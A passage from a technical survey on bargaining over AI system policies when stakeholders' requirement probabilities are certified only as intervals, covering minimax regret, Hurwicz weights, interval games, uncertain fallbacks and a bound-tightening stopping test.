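*Regret* measures how much worse the chosen policy could turn out than the best alternative. Under the minimax regret rule, which goes back to a 1951 paper by Savage, the parties choose the policy whose largest possible regret is smallest. If they choose A, the worst case is that A's product is 0.395 and B's is 0.602, a regret of 0.207. If they choose B, the worst case is that B's product is 0.504 and A's is 0.729, a regret of 0.225. They would therefore choose A under this rule, but B if they compared only the lower bounds.

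Anderson and Zachary (2022), in *Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty*, explain why planners of public infrastructure like minimax regret. It needs no probabilities, and its clear procedure protects the planner from suspicions of favouritism. It also avoids a weakness of looking only at worst cases. Suppose one policy satisfies a requirement with probability 0.95 in normal conditions and 0.10 in a disaster, and another with probability 0.60 and 0.11. Comparing lower bounds favours the second policy because it does 0.01 better in a disaster, which neither handles well. Minimax regret favours the first, whose largest regret is 0.01, compared with 0.35 for the second. In a small simulation with three options, two equally likely scenarios and random costs between 0 and 1, Anderson and Zachary found that minimax regret gave an average cost of 0.329, compared with 0.343 for choosing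 by the worst case.

With only two policies and separate intervals, minimax regret implicitly uses a fixed Hurwicz weight of 0.5, so no one has to choose the weight. A has the smaller regret exactly when u(B) − l(A) is less than u(A) − l(B), that is, when A's interval has the higher midpoint. For the Nash products, the midpoints are 0.562 and 0.553.

Minimax regret can behave quite differently with more policies, because each policy's regret depends on the others available. *Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions* (2026) treats it as well known that the rule violates the independence of irrelevant alternatives, the principle that adding an option nobody chooses shouldn't change the choice. Suppose the verifier has proved nothing about a new policy C, so its Nash product could be anywhere in [0, 1]. The largest regrets are now 0.605 for A, 0.496 for B and 0.729 for C, so the rule switches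 from A to B.

If one policy could be perfect, the regret of every other policy is 1 minus its lower bound, so minimising regret means maximising the lower bound. The same is true whenever the verifier proves only lower bounds, because any policy could then be perfect. Anderson and Zachary warn that companies competing for a project could exploit the way regret depends on the list of options. Here, party 1 does better under B and could get B chosen by submitting an unverified policy that nobody intends to run. Requiring a minimum certified lower bound would exclude such a policy.

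### What separate intervals lose

So far each requirement has had its own interval. If the same unknown affects both requirements, separate intervals can leave out something important.

Suppose a policy's scores for two parties depend on which of two exits a crowd uses. The scores are (0.9, 0.6) with one exit and (0.6, 0.9) with the other. Each party's interval is [0.6, 0.9], so the product of the lower bounds is 0.36. But the two scores are never both 0.6, and their product is 0.54 whichever exit the crowd uses. An alternative policy that certainly gives (0.7, 0.7) has a product of 0.49, so it ranks above the first policy if the product is computed from lower bounds, but below it if the product is computed from the actual scores.

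Hurwicz scores don't fix this. At a weight of 0.5 each party scores 0.75, and the product, 0.5625, is higher than the true product in any possible world. The utilitarian rule has the same problem as the Nash rule, because the lower bounds add up to 1.2 while the true sum is always 1.5. Hahn and colleagues' search for the worst weighted sum would find the true sum of 1.5. The egalitarian rule loses nothing by using the lower bounds, because it depends only on the lowest score of any party in any world. That score is 0.6 whether one minimizes over parties or worlds first.

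*Necessary and sufficient conditions for Pareto efficiency in robust multiobjective optimization* (Bokrantz and Fredriksson, 2013) gives an example from proton therapy for prostate cancer, where doctors want to give the tumour its full dose while sparing the rectum. Bokrantz and Fredriksson model errors in the patient's position with 27 scenarios, one with no error and 26 in which the beams are off by 1 cm along one or more axes. The same shift affects both goals, so planning for each goal's own worst shift protects against two different shifts at once, which can't happen. They find that this lowers the plan's quality under the errors that can happen.

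When there are several goals, "the worst case" has no clear meaning until someone decides how to trade them off. A bargaining rule provides that trade-off. For each policy, the parties can calculate the Nash product in every possible world and take the lowest value, then choose the policy whose lowest value is highest.

Separate intervals are enough when the uncertainties are unrelated. *Multi-objective minmax robust combinatorial optimization with cardinality-constrained uncertainty* (2017) points out that separate and joint worst cases then select the same solutions. Verifier slack is often unrelated in this way. If two proofs are loose for different reasons, the certificates don't rule out any combination of true scores within the intervals. Model ambiguity is more likely to be shared, since a single crowd or weather system can affect everyone's requirement.

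Sometimes nobody knows whether the uncertainties are related. Urenda and Kreinovich, in *Economic Decision Making under Interval Uncertainty*, consider two uncertain gains that could depend on each other in any way. They calculate the Hurwicz score of the total under each possible form of dependence, and then the Hurwicz score of the resulting range. The result equals the sum of the two gains' separate scores. They address sums, but the same calculation works for the product of two gains that can't be negative, and gives exactly the product of the separate scores. Afravi and Kreinovich's formula therefore suits parties that share a weight and know nothing about the dependence. If the world model does describe the dependence, the formula discards that information.

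Maximising the worst-case joint product can select a policy that neither party prefers. In the example with the exits, each party's own lower bound is 0.6 under the uncertain policy and 0.7 under the certain one. If both care only about what they are guaranteed, both prefer the certain policy, but the rule selects the uncertain one. The rule is right only for parties that have agreed to judge the result by its Nash product in every possible world. Parties that want guarantees for themselves should keep separate bounds and accept the lower product.

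### Who chooses the weight

In Afravi and Kreinovich's proposal, each party has its own weight. Party 1's intervals for A and B are so narrow that party 2's weight determines the choice between them. The Nash rule selects A if party 2's weight is above about 0.47, whatever weight party 1 uses. If party 2 is cautious, the rule selects B, which is actually worse for party 2.

A party may also represent many people who differ in how cautious they are. Huynh and colleagues calculate what share of a group prefers each of two intervals. Party 2's members prefer A's [0.50, 0.90] to B's [0.60, 0.70] if they put a weight above 1/3 on the upper end. If the members' weights are spread evenly between 0 and 1, two thirds of them prefer A. The group could therefore settle its position by majority vote, without first agreeing on a weight.

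If parties report their own weights, they can gain by misreporting them. In the one-sided example, party 2 gets 0.461 if it reports a weight of 0.5 and 0.707 if it reports 0. Fixing a common weight before anyone sees the certificates would prevent this, but the parties would have to agree on it. Even a single person's weight may be uncertain, and Hope, Kosheleva and Kreinovich, in *What If We Only Know Hurwicz's Optimism-Pessimism Parameter with Interval Uncertainty?*, consider the case where it is known only as an interval.

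How to choose the Hurwicz weight depends on why the intervals are wide. If the width comes from verifier slack, there is a true score, and engineers could use past systems whose exact values they later obtained to estimate where it tends to lie in the interval. They could then set the weight for each kind of requirement accordingly, and the Hurwicz score would be a best estimate. If the width comes from model ambiguity, there is no single true score to estimate, and the weight expresses how much risk people are willing to take. That choice belongs to the stakeholders, and a verification team that sets one default weight for everything makes it for them.

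The ends of an interval also depend on the modeller's choices. Anderson and Zachary criticise minimax rules for replacing arbitrary probabilities with a similarly arbitrary choice of a few scenarios. They show that at most n + 1 scenarios determine the answer for a decision with n continuous variables. Similarly, adding one extreme behaviour to the world model can lower l for a whole class of policies, however unlikely everyone thinks that behaviour is.

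### Returning more than one policy

The parties could also decline to choose a single weight and accept that some policies can't be ranked. In *Decision-making under interval uncertainty revisited*, Kosheleva, Kreinovich and Pham (2020) drop the requirement that every pair of intervals be comparable. Under conditions otherwise similar to those for the Hurwicz score, they get two weights instead of one. The wider interval ranks at least as high as the narrower one if its Hurwicz score is at least as high at the lower weight, and the narrower one ranks at least as high as the wider one if its score is at least as high at the upper weight. If neither condition holds, the two intervals are unranked. With weights of 0.2 and 0.6, party 2 can't rank A and B, because B scores higher at 0.2 (0.62 against 0.58) and A scores higher at 0.6 (0.74 against 0.66). The ranking is complete only if the two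 weights are equal, which gives the ordinary Hurwicz score.

Bargaining theory has begun to study rules that return several outcomes. Nakada and Nakamura (2025), in *The Coarse Nash Bargaining Solutions*, consider a case where options a and b can't be ranked, so a rule returns both. Then option c appears, which is better than a but can't be ranked against b. It seems sensible to drop a and return b and c, but a standard axiom behind the Nash rule forbids this, because it requires a to stay if b does. Nakada and Nakamura weaken the axiom and characterise the rules it then allows. One of them counts a change as an improvement only if everyone gains or the Nash product rises by more than a set threshold. With a 10% threshold, this rule returns both A and B at a Hurwicz weight of 0.5, where their Nash products differ by 1.4%. On lower bounds, B is better for both parties, so the rule returns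 only B.

Their theory assumes exact utilities, and its rules return several outcomes because the parties' claims are hard to weigh against each other. The parties here could combine it with interval scores, but no theorem covers the combination. The theory is better established for a single decision maker with imprecise probabilities. *Archimedean Choice Functions* (De Bock, 2020) gives axioms that characterise maximality and E-admissibility exactly.

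An obvious objection to returning a set of policies is that the AI system can run only one. If the parties can't choose from the set, they end up with the fallback, which favors whoever likes it best. The set can also be too large to be useful. When the bounds are vacuous, none of these rules discards any policy.

But forcing a choice also has drawbacks. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, study an AI system that learns what a person wants from the person's choices. They prove that someone who has to choose between options they can't compare will look irrational to the system, because they may choose differently the next time. Similarly, a stakeholder pressed to name a Hurwicz weight could give different answers at different times, and the policy would change with the answer.

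Another advantage of interval dominance, maximality and E-admissibility, which Troffaes points out, is that the set they return shrinks as knowledge improves, whereas choosing by the worst case usually gives a single answer even in complete ignorance. The parties can therefore judge from the size of the set how much their certificates have settled. If several policies remain because of verifier slack, the parties can have the verifier narrow the intervals before they decide. If several remain because of model ambiguity, it is correct to return them all, and the parties can choose among them by best estimate, vote or lottery, as long as they agree on the method beforehand.

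## What interval-valued game theory offers

Game theorists have studied payoffs known only to lie within intervals since at least 2003, but mostly for problems other than choosing a joint policy. Some of this work is about how to divide an uncertain sum of money, and some is about predicting what players do when each acts separately. Work on bargaining under uncertainty is closer to what the stakeholders need, although the uncertainty there is usually represented by a list of possible exact problems instead of intervals.

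### Dividing an uncertain sum

A coalition is any group of players, including a single player. In a cooperative game, each coalition has a worth, the amount its members can secure by working together. In a *cooperative interval game*, this worth is an interval. *Convex Interval Games* (Alparslan Gök, Branzei and Tijs, 2009) studies two ways to divide the worth of the group of all players.

The *interval core* contains the divisions that no coalition has a reason to reject. A division gives each player an interval, and these intervals add up to the worth of the whole group. For every coalition, the sum of the members' intervals must have lower and upper ends at least as high as those of the coalition's own worth.

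The *interval Shapley value* is a single division of the players' joint worth. Each player's share is the average amount by which they raise the group's worth when they join it, taken over all possible orders in which the players can join one at a time.

Suppose player 1 alone is worth [0.1, 0.2], player 2 alone is worth exactly 0.2, and the pair is worth [0.6, 0.9].

| Order of entry | Player 1 receives | Player 2 receives |
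|---|---|---|
| Player 1 first | [0.1, 0.2] | [0.5, 0.7] |
| Player 2 first | [0.4, 0.7] | [0.2, 0.2] |
| Average (Shapley value) | [0.25, 0.45] | [0.35, 0.45] |

The two shares add up to [0.6, 0.9]. Each share is better than what its player has alone, so this division is in the interval core. The core also contains many other divisions, including those in the first two rows of the table.

We get [0.5, 0.7] by subtracting the lower end of [0.1, 0.2] from the lower end of [0.6, 0.9], and the upper end from the upper end. This works only if the interval we subtract is no wider than the one we subtract it from. If player 1 alone were worth [0.1, 0.5], player 2 would receive "[0.5, 0.4]", which isn't an interval. Alparslan Gök and colleagues therefore define the interval Shapley value only for *size-monotonic* games, in which a coalition's interval never gets narrower when new members join. A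 verifier's bounds could easily violate this condition, because the policy one party would choose alone may be harder to verify than the compromise.

Ramon Moore's subtraction, already used for gains over an uncertain fallback, is always defined. It covers every possible difference, so [0.6, 0.9] minus [0.1, 0.2] is [0.6 − 0.2, 0.9 − 0.1], or [0.4, 0.8]. But player 2's average becomes [0.30, 0.50], and the shares now add up to [0.55, 0.95] rather than [0.6, 0.9]. *Some Properties of Interval Shapley Values* (Ishihara and Shino, 2023) gives axioms for values based on each kind of subtraction, including a modified efficiency condition for Moore's version.

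None of this applies directly to choosing a policy, because players in these games divide a sum that they can transfer to one another. Under policy A, each party's requirement holds with probability 0.80, and party 1 can't transfer 0.10 of its probability to party 2. The parties can only move to another policy or lottery, which may lower party 1's probability by more than it raises party 2's.

The approach also depends on the players learning the exact sum after they agree. Alparslan Gök and colleagues call an agreement on intervals alone a very weak contract, and require the players to write down how they will divide the sum once they know it. If the pair in the example earns 0.7, a third of the way up [0.6, 0.9], each player could take the amount a third of the way up their own interval, or about 0.317 and 0.383. Stakeholders cannot apply such a rule, because after deployment they see whether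 a requirement held but not the probability that it would.

Cooperative interval games could still help the parties share money, such as the cost of verification or compensation for whoever likes the chosen policy least. For example, *An interval-valued cooperative game method with power asymmetry for benefit allocation* (Hong, Wei and colleagues, 2026) divides the benefits of marine fishery insurance in a simplified three-player example, using voting weights to represent unequal power. The resulting allocation satisfies the paper's stability conditions, while a power-adjusted version of the interval Shapley value doesn't.

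Hong and colleagues also need to rank intervals when one lies inside the other. They score the statement "this interval is not greater than that one" between 0 and 1. For party 2, the interval is [0.60, 0.70] under B and [0.50, 0.90] under A. The statement "B's interval is not greater than A's" scores 2/3, which is the difference between the upper ends (0.20) divided by the difference between the widths (0.30). This score equals the share of Hurwicz weights at which party 2 prefers A, so when one interval contains the other, setting a threshold on the score amounts to choosing a Hurwicz weight.

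### When each player acts separately

A Nash equilibrium is a combination of strategies in which no player can do better by changing only their own. *Equilibrium and dominance in fuzzy games* (Mallozzi and Vidal-Puga, 2022) shows that the obvious ways to extend this idea to intervals lose important properties. The paper studies games whose payoffs are fuzzy sets, which include ordinary intervals as a special case.

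In a *tight* equilibrium, each player's interval is at least as good as any they could get by switching strategies. In a *loose* equilibrium, no switch gives a better interval, though some switches may give one that the player can't compare with the current one. Ordinary games with finitely many strategies always have an equilibrium if players can randomise. Mallozzi and Vidal-Puga prove that, under the same conditions, interval-valued games always have a loose equilibrium, but they may not have a tight one.

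Dominance has a worse problem. In an ordinary game, players can repeatedly eliminate strategies that are never better than some alternative and sometimes worse. If this procedure settles the game, the result is an equilibrium. Mallozzi and Vidal-Puga give a counterexample with intervals, in which player 1 chooses the row, player 2 chooses the column, and player 1's payoff comes first:

| | Left | Centre | Right |
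|---|---|---|---|
| Up | 1, [3, 4] | [3, 4], 0 | 0, [2, 4] |
| Middle | [0, 3], [0, 1] | 2, [3, 4] | 3, 0 |
| Down | 2, [0, 1] | 1, [1, 2] | 3, [2, 4] |

1. Player 1 eliminates down in favour of middle. Middle is better against centre (2 against 1) and equal against right. Against left, the payoffs [0, 3] and 2 are incomparable, so they don't count against middle.
2. Player 2 eliminates right in favour of left, which is better against both remaining rows.
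3. Player 1 eliminates middle in favour of up, which is better against centre. Against left, 1 and [0, 3] are incomparable.
4. Player 2 eliminates centre in favour of left.

The procedure leads the players to choose up and left, where player 1 gets 1. But player 1 could get 2 by switching to down, so this isn't even a loose equilibrium. The procedure fails because incomparability isn't transitive. Neither 1 nor 2 can be ranked against [0, 3], yet 1 is less than 2.

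Mallozzi and Vidal-Puga repair the procedure by requiring each player to use a single Hurwicz weight, strictly between 0 and 1, throughout. Playing middle against left is then worth three times player 1's weight. Player 1 can eliminate down only if that value is at least 2, and can later eliminate middle only if the value is at most 1, so no single weight permits both steps. Mallozzi and Vidal-Puga prove that any outcome of the repaired procedure is an equilibrium at the chosen weights. Such an equilibrium always exists with ordinary intervals and randomised strategies, although the repaired procedure may not reach it.

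Stakeholders who choose one policy together have no separate strategies, so an equilibrium doesn't tell them which policy to choose. They could make the same mistake about incomparable intervals, though. Suppose they replace the current policy whenever one party gains and the other can't show that it loses:

| | Party 1's score | Party 2's score |
|---|---|---|
| First policy | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| Second policy | 0.51 | [0.40, 0.90] |
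| Third policy | 0.52 | 0.60 |

Party 2 can't object to either step. After both steps, it has lost 0.10 for certain, and party 1 has gained only 0.02. If both comparisons used the same Hurwicz weight, party 2 could object to at least one step.

*Robust games* avoid incomparable intervals by having each player maximise their worst-case payoff, given what the others do. *Insights on the Theory of Robust Games* (Crespi, Radi and Rocca, 2020) shows that equilibria exist under standard conditions, and that each is also an approximate equilibrium of the game without uncertainty, meaning that no player could gain more than some amount ε in that game by switching alone. This ε measures the extra payoff a player could get by reducing their own uncertainty while the others keep their actions fixed. For instance, if party 2 chose alone between A and B by their lower bounds, it would choose B and give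 up 0.80 − 0.65 = 0.15.

Like the loss limit for bargaining over lower bounds, this result ties the loss to the looseness of the bounds. But ε limits only what one player could gain by changing strategy alone. Players in an ordinary equilibrium may all be far from their best joint outcome, and ε does not measure that loss. Crespi and colleagues also prove a converse: any approximate equilibrium becomes a robust equilibrium under a suitable choice of uncertainty. In one of their examples, two identical firms have a single, symmetric equilibrium without uncertainty but several equilibria with it, some asymmetric. An analyst who can choose the set of possible worlds can therefore strongly influence the prediction.

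Li, Zou and Li (2026), in *Weak Pareto–Nash equilibria in generalized interval-valued multiobjective games with fuzzy constraint mappings*, study games in which each player has several objectives and an interval payoff for each. They prove that a weak Pareto–Nash equilibrium exists under continuity and convexity conditions. In such an equilibrium, no player can switch to a feasible strategy that raises both ends of every one of their intervals. They apply the theorem to price competition between two firms.

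Existence is easy to guarantee here because the condition excludes so little. If one player chose between A and B using both parties' intervals as criteria, the condition would exclude neither policy, because neither beats the other on all four endpoints.

The subtraction that Li and colleagues use would also be risky for measuring gains over a fallback. It subtracts lower end from lower end and upper end from upper end, as the interval Shapley value does, then swaps the two results if the first is larger. In the earlier example with an existing controller, party 2's interval was [0.70, 0.80] under the new policy and [0.60, 0.90] under the controller. This subtraction gives a change of [−0.10, 0.10], which misses the true change of −0.13. Moore's subtraction gives [−0.20, 0.20], which contains it.

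These theories are more useful for predicting the fallback. If talks between two grid operators fail and each runs its own controller, the result depends on both choices, so the fallback is the outcome of a game. *Characteristic functions for cooperative interval games* (Parilina, Savaşkan and colleagues, 2024) calculates what a coalition can secure when everyone outside it plays against it. With exact payoffs and randomised strategies, the coalition can secure the same amount whether it commits first or second. With intervals, the two amounts can differ, and both depend on how the players rank intervals. The parties may therefore have to bargain without knowing the fallback exactly.

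### Bargaining with an uncertain fallback

In this version of the example with the quarter circle of policies, the parties know their scores exactly. Party 1's fallback is 0, and Party 2's is either 0 or 0.6, with equal odds. The parties can wait until they know Party 2's fallback, or settle now using its expected value of 0.3.

| Rule | If the fallback is 0 | If the fallback is 0.6 | Average from waiting | Settling now |
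|---|---|---|---|---|
| Egalitarian | (0.707, 0.707) | (0.340, 0.940) | (0.524, 0.824) | (0.541, 0.841) |
| Nash | (0.707, 0.707) | (0.488, 0.873) | (0.598, 0.790) | (0.618, 0.786) |

Under the egalitarian rule, both parties do better by settling now, but under the Nash rule, party 2 does slightly better by waiting. *Disagreement-point concavity* rules out this incentive to delay by requiring that, whatever the possible fallbacks and their odds, each party does at least as well by settling now based on the expected fallback as it would on average by waiting.

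The egalitarian rule always meets the requirement. Suppose it gives both parties a gain of t with one fallback and s with the other. A lottery between the two agreements gives each party the average of t and s over the expected fallback, so the rule gives them at least that much if they settle now. The same argument works for the *proportional rules*, which keep the parties' gains in some other fixed ratio. Thomson and Chun (1990), in *Bargaining with Uncertain Disagreement Points*, used disagreement-point concavity to characterise these rules. Bossert and Peters (2021), in *Individual disagreement point concavity and the bargaining problem*, later characterised them using a weaker version of the condition.

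*Axioms concerning uncertain disagreement points in 2-person bargaining problems* (Chun, 2021) uses axioms about uncertain fallbacks to characterise a larger family, the linear solutions. This family includes both the egalitarian and the Nash rule, so a theory of uncertain fallbacks doesn't have to exclude the Nash rule. Whether it does depends on how strongly the parties want to prevent delay.

The Nash rule gives the same agreement if the fallback moves part of the way towards that agreement in a straight line, so this kind of uncertainty about the fallback doesn't affect it. *Characterizing the Nash and Raiffa Bargaining Solutions by Disagreement Point Axioms* uses this property as the main axiom in a derivation of the Nash rule. For example, a fallback of (0, 0.6) leads to the agreement (0.488, 0.873), and moving the fallback halfway to that agreement, to (0.244, 0.736), doesn't change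 it. Under the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule, moving the fallback halfway to the agreement changes the agreement from (0.515, 0.857) to (0.502, 0.865).

Disagreement-point concavity requires probabilities for the possible fallbacks, which certified intervals don't provide. Bossert and Peters (1999) avoid using probabilities in *Efficient Solutions to Bargaining Problems with Uncertain Disagreement Points*, a University of Nottingham discussion paper. In their model, the parties know that the fallback is one of two points, and each party judges a bargaining rule by the smaller of its gains under the two. A rule is *maximin efficient* if no other pair of agreements, one for each fallback, would raise every party's smaller gain.

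If the fallback on the quarter circle is either (0, 0.6) or (0.6, 0), each party's smaller gain across the two cases is 0.340 under the egalitarian rule, 0.273 under Nash, 0.257 under Kalai–Smorodinsky and 0.107 under the utilitarian rule.

The Nash rule does worse because party 1 gains more with the first fallback and party 2 gains more with the second. The parties could shift a little from party 1 to party 2 with the first fallback, and from party 2 to party 1 with the second. Each party would give up some of its larger gain and add to its smaller one, so both smaller gains would rise. Such a trade is impossible only if changing the fallback raises everyone's gain or lowers everyone's gain. Bossert and Peters prove that the maximin efficient rules are exactly those that choose Pareto-optimal agreements and under which everyone's gains move in the same direction when the fallback changes.

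Such a rule follows a path along which no party's gain falls while another's rises, and chooses the point where the path meets the frontier. The gains along the path can depend on the set of available agreements, but not on the fallback. The path doesn't have to start at the fallback, so some of these rules can leave a party worse off than without an agreement. If the parties rule that out, the path must start at the fallback, as it does under the egalitarian rule, which follows the diagonal. Bossert and Peters also show that no rule is efficient in the corresponding sense if each party looks only at its larger gain, because the parties could always raise everyone's best case by favouring one of them in the first case and another in the second.

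Uncertainty about the policies' scores is closer to the stakeholders' problem than uncertainty about the fallback. Bossert, Nosal and Sadanand (1996), in *Bargaining under Uncertainty and the Monotone Path Solutions*, study parties that don't know which combinations of scores are achievable. If the parties judge by the worst case, the only continuous rules that are efficient before the uncertainty is resolved are generalisations of the egalitarian rule. If they put any weight on the best case (including a Hurwicz weight strictly between 0 and 1), the only rules left are dictatorial ones, which always favour the same party.

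This looks like a serious objection to bargaining over Hurwicz scores, but it depends partly on continuity. With two possible problems and a Hurwicz weight of 0.5, each party's score is the plain average of its two outcomes. The utilitarian rule is then efficient because it maximises the sum of these averages, but it isn't continuous. On a straight frontier, a tiny change in scores can move its choice from one end to the other.

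The objection also concerns a rule that the parties adopt now and apply after they learn which problem they face. If they instead have to choose one policy while the uncertainty remains, a Hurwicz score with a fixed weight gives each policy a single number, and the Nash rule applies to those numbers as usual.

*Minimax Regret and Efficient Bargaining Under Uncertainty* (Peters and Bossert, 2001) finds a similar result for parties who want to minimise their largest regret. Two such parties can use rules that follow a path from the *utopia point*, where each party would get its largest possible gain. With more than two parties, only dictatorial rules are efficient, unless regret takes account of each party's scale.

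The guaranteed gains in these models also depend on learning the fallback before choosing the policy. In the example with fallbacks of (0, 0.6) and (0.6, 0), the egalitarian rule guarantees each party a gain of 0.340 because it can choose a different policy in each case. If the parties must commit to one policy first, each must allow for a fallback of 0.6. All four rules then choose (0.707, 0.707), which guarantees a gain of only 0.107. In *Stochastic Nash Bargaining* (2020), the parties also commit in advance, but to a split of a project's uncertain profits. They can shift risk to whoever minds it least, which a policy with fixed probabilities doesn't allow.

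### What happens to Nash's axioms

*Bargaining Solutions* (2026), a set of lecture notes, proves that the Nash rule is the only one that satisfies four axioms. Pareto optimality excludes an agreement if another would help one party without hurting anyone. Anonymity requires the rule to treat the parties alike. Linearity extends scale invariance by also requiring the choice to stay the same when the same amount is added to a party's scores and fallback. Independence of irrelevant alternatives requires the choice to stay the same when unchosen options are removed.

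Whether these axioms still hold for intervals depends on how the parties use them. They could reduce each interval to a number, such as the lower bound or a Hurwicz score, and apply the Nash rule to those numbers. Or they could calculate an interval for each policy's Nash product and use interval dominance to discard policies. The table assumes an exactly known fallback and positive gains, and its entries follow from the definitions.

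| Axiom | Reduce each interval to a number | Keep the intervals and use interval dominance |
|---|---|---|
| Pareto optimality | Holds for the numbers, but can fail for the true scores | Holds for improvements that the separate intervals prove |
| Anonymity | Holds if every party uses the same formula | Holds |
| Linearity | Holds for lower bounds and for Hurwicz scores with a fixed weight | Holds |
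| Independence of irrelevant alternatives | Holds if each policy's number depends only on its own interval | Holds when discarded policies disappear, but not in the stronger form for rules that return sets |
| A single set of scores, if lotteries are available | Yes | Often no |

If the parties reduce each interval to a number, Nash's theorem still applies, but to those numbers and not to the true satisfaction probabilities. Anonymity, for instance, no longer ensures equal treatment of requirements that are equally easy to satisfy. In the quarter-circle example, the true problem is symmetric, but a constant gap on requirement 2 moved the Nash outcome to (0.651, 0.759).

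If the parties keep the intervals, Pareto optimality becomes much weaker. Most interval games would rank [0.51, 0.71] above [0.50, 0.70] because both ends are higher. That is a reasonable preference between uncertain payoffs, but the first true score could still be lower, for example 0.52 against 0.69. Interval dominance therefore doesn't count a move from the second interval to the first as an improvement.

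Independence of irrelevant alternatives has two versions, the stronger of which is the Arrow axiom, which Nakada and Nakamura weaken. When options are removed, it requires the rule to return exactly the previously chosen options that remain, if there are any. Suppose a policy D has a Nash product in [0.300, 0.450]. B's product is at least 0.504, so interval dominance discards D and returns A and B. If B becomes unavailable, the Arrow axiom requires the rule to return only A. But A's product might be as low as 0.395, so without B nothing proves that D is worse than the best remaining policy, and interval dominance returns both A and D. The axiom seems too strong here, because only B's lower bound ruled out D.

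No published bargaining rule appears to rest on axioms stated directly for interval scores. Afravi and Kreinovich put Hurwicz scores into the Nash product, but this combines two existing theories without deriving the combination from its own axioms. *A New (Simplified) Derivation of Nash's Bargaining Solution* (Nguyen, Bokati and Kreinovich, 2020) derives the Nash product without assuming that the group can rank every pair of alternatives, but it still assumes that each person has an exact utility. *Rational Bargaining* (2026) lets a rule return several outcomes and covers finite sets of options without lotteries, but it also assumes exact utilities and an exact fallback.

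The nearest substitute may be multicriteria bargaining, in which each party judges an agreement by several criteria. Mármol, Monroy and Hinojosa (2005) extend the egalitarian idea to this setting in *Generalized maximin solutions in multicriteria bargaining*. The stakeholders could treat the lower and upper bounds of an interval as two criteria and try to raise the lowest score any party gets on each. Under policy A, the smallest lower bound is 0.50 and the smallest upper bound is 0.81. Under policy B, they are 0.60 and 0.70. Neither policy is better on both criteria, so the parties would still have to decide how much the upper bounds matter.

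## The case for tightening the bounds until the choice is settled

Lower bounds, best estimates and Hurwicz scores can lead to different policies from the same certificates, but only while the certified intervals are wide enough. The parties could keep running the verifier until all these scores lead to the same policy. They would still need to agree on a bargaining rule, but not on how to score an interval.

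### The stopping test

The leader is the policy with the largest product of gains at its lower bounds. Under the Nash rule, the choice is settled once that product is at least as large as every rival's product at its upper bounds. The leader's true product can't be below its lower-bound product, and no rival's true product can be above its upper-bound product, so the leader is best on the true scores. It is also best on any other scores within the intervals, including Hurwicz scores with any weight.

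The Nash product lies in [0.395, 0.729] under policy A and in [0.504, 0.602] under policy B. Most of A's range comes from requirement 2, where its certified interval is [0.50, 0.90]. Raising that interval's lower bound to about 0.762 (0.602/0.79) would settle the choice for A, and lowering its upper bound to about 0.622 (0.504/0.81) would settle it for B. A's true score on requirement 2 is 0.80, so a sound verifier can raise the lower bound far enough to settle the choice for A, but it can never lower the upper bound below 0.80 to settle it for B.

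The verifier should tighten A's interval for requirement 2 first, because tightening the other three intervals can't settle the choice by itself. Even if the verifier computed those three exactly, A's product could be anywhere from 0.40 to 0.72, and B's would be 0.5525.

The other rules need different amounts of proof. With everything else unchanged, a lower bound of 0.70 settles the choice between A and B under the egalitarian rule, and 0.77 settles it under the utilitarian rule. The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule selects a lottery whose odds depend on the exact scores, so the verifier can only narrow the range of possible odds.

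Sui and Tang (2026), in *Certify the Decision, Not Every Score*, study a similar test for choosing the candidates with the lowest risk. They prove the test is both necessary and sufficient when the candidates' scores can vary independently within their intervals. The same reasoning works for Nash products. If the test fails, the leader could be at its lower bounds while some rival is at its upper bounds, in which case the rival is better.

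If the parties allow lotteries, the test must be slightly stricter, because a lottery between two policies can have a larger Nash product than either. Each party's ratio is the rival's gain at its upper bound divided by the leader's gain at its lower bound. The leader beats every lottery if, for each rival, the parties' ratios average at most 1. For B against A, party 1's ratio is 0.86/0.79, or 1.089, so party 2's ratio can be at most 0.911. A's lower bound for requirement 2 must therefore reach 0.768 instead of 0.762.

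### Choosing which bound to tighten

An *anytime* verifier has valid lower and upper bounds whenever someone interrupts it, and the bounds move closer together the longer it runs. Value iteration can work this way. Suppose that at each step under policy A, the system satisfies requirement 2 with probability 0.4, fails permanently with probability 0.1 and otherwise tries again. If x is a bound on the satisfaction probability, 0.4 + 0.5x is a better one. Starting from 0 gives lower bounds of 0.4, 0.6, 0.7, 0.75 and 0.775. Starting from 1 gives upper bounds of 0.9, 0.85, 0.825, 0.813 and 0.806. After five updates, the lower bound is high enough to settle the choice for A. (In some models the system can loop forever without succeeding or failing. The upper bound can then get stuck, so the verifier has to find such loops first.)

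With many policies, the verifier also needs a rule for choosing which interval to tighten next. Such rules can come from *best-arm identification*, the study of how to find the best of several options from as few noisy measurements as possible. *Optimal Best Arm Identification under Differential Privacy* (2025) describes a well-known method, LUCB, which repeatedly measures the option with the highest estimate and whichever other option has the highest upper confidence bound. It stops when the first option's lower bound exceeds the other's upper bound. LUCB is simple, but other methods need fewer measurements when the permitted error is very small.

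Huang, Ajallooeian and colleagues (2017), in *Structured Best Arm Identification with Fixed Confidence*, extend LUCB to options whose value is a known function of several unknown quantities. A policy's Nash product is such a function of its satisfaction probabilities. With an exactly known fallback, their algorithm becomes:

1. Calculate each policy's product of gains at its lower bounds and at its upper bounds.
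2. Make the policy with the highest lower product the leader. Among the rest, make the one with the highest upper product the challenger.
3. If the leader's lower product is at least the challenger's upper product, stop and choose the leader.
4. Otherwise, pick one requirement for the leader and one for the challenger, simulate each policy once more, and update those two intervals. Return to step 1.

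The algorithm builds its intervals so that, with probability at least 1 − δ, they are all valid at every stage. When they are, it chooses the best policy. This guarantee requires only that a policy's value never falls when one of its scores rises. If the verifier supplies proved bounds instead of simulations, the guarantee holds with certainty.

Huang and colleagues also give an upper limit on the number of measurements, which grows roughly as 1/Δ², where Δ is the difference in value between the best policy and the second best. Their result assumes that a policy's overall interval always fits inside the interval for one of its requirements. This is true for the egalitarian rule, where a policy's value is its smallest score, but not for the Nash rule, which multiplies gains. However, if gains lie between 0 and 1, the interval for a product of two gains is no wider than the sum of the widths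 of their intervals. An algorithm that always simulates the requirement with the wider interval will therefore still stop if one policy is strictly best, and the effort required still grows roughly as 1/Δ².

A margin of 0.028 on each of the four scores is enough to settle the choice between A and B if the observed frequencies match the true probabilities. Hoeffding's inequality gives margins this small after about 4,200 runs of each policy, with 99% confidence that all four hold. An algorithm that checks its intervals after every run needs somewhat more runs.

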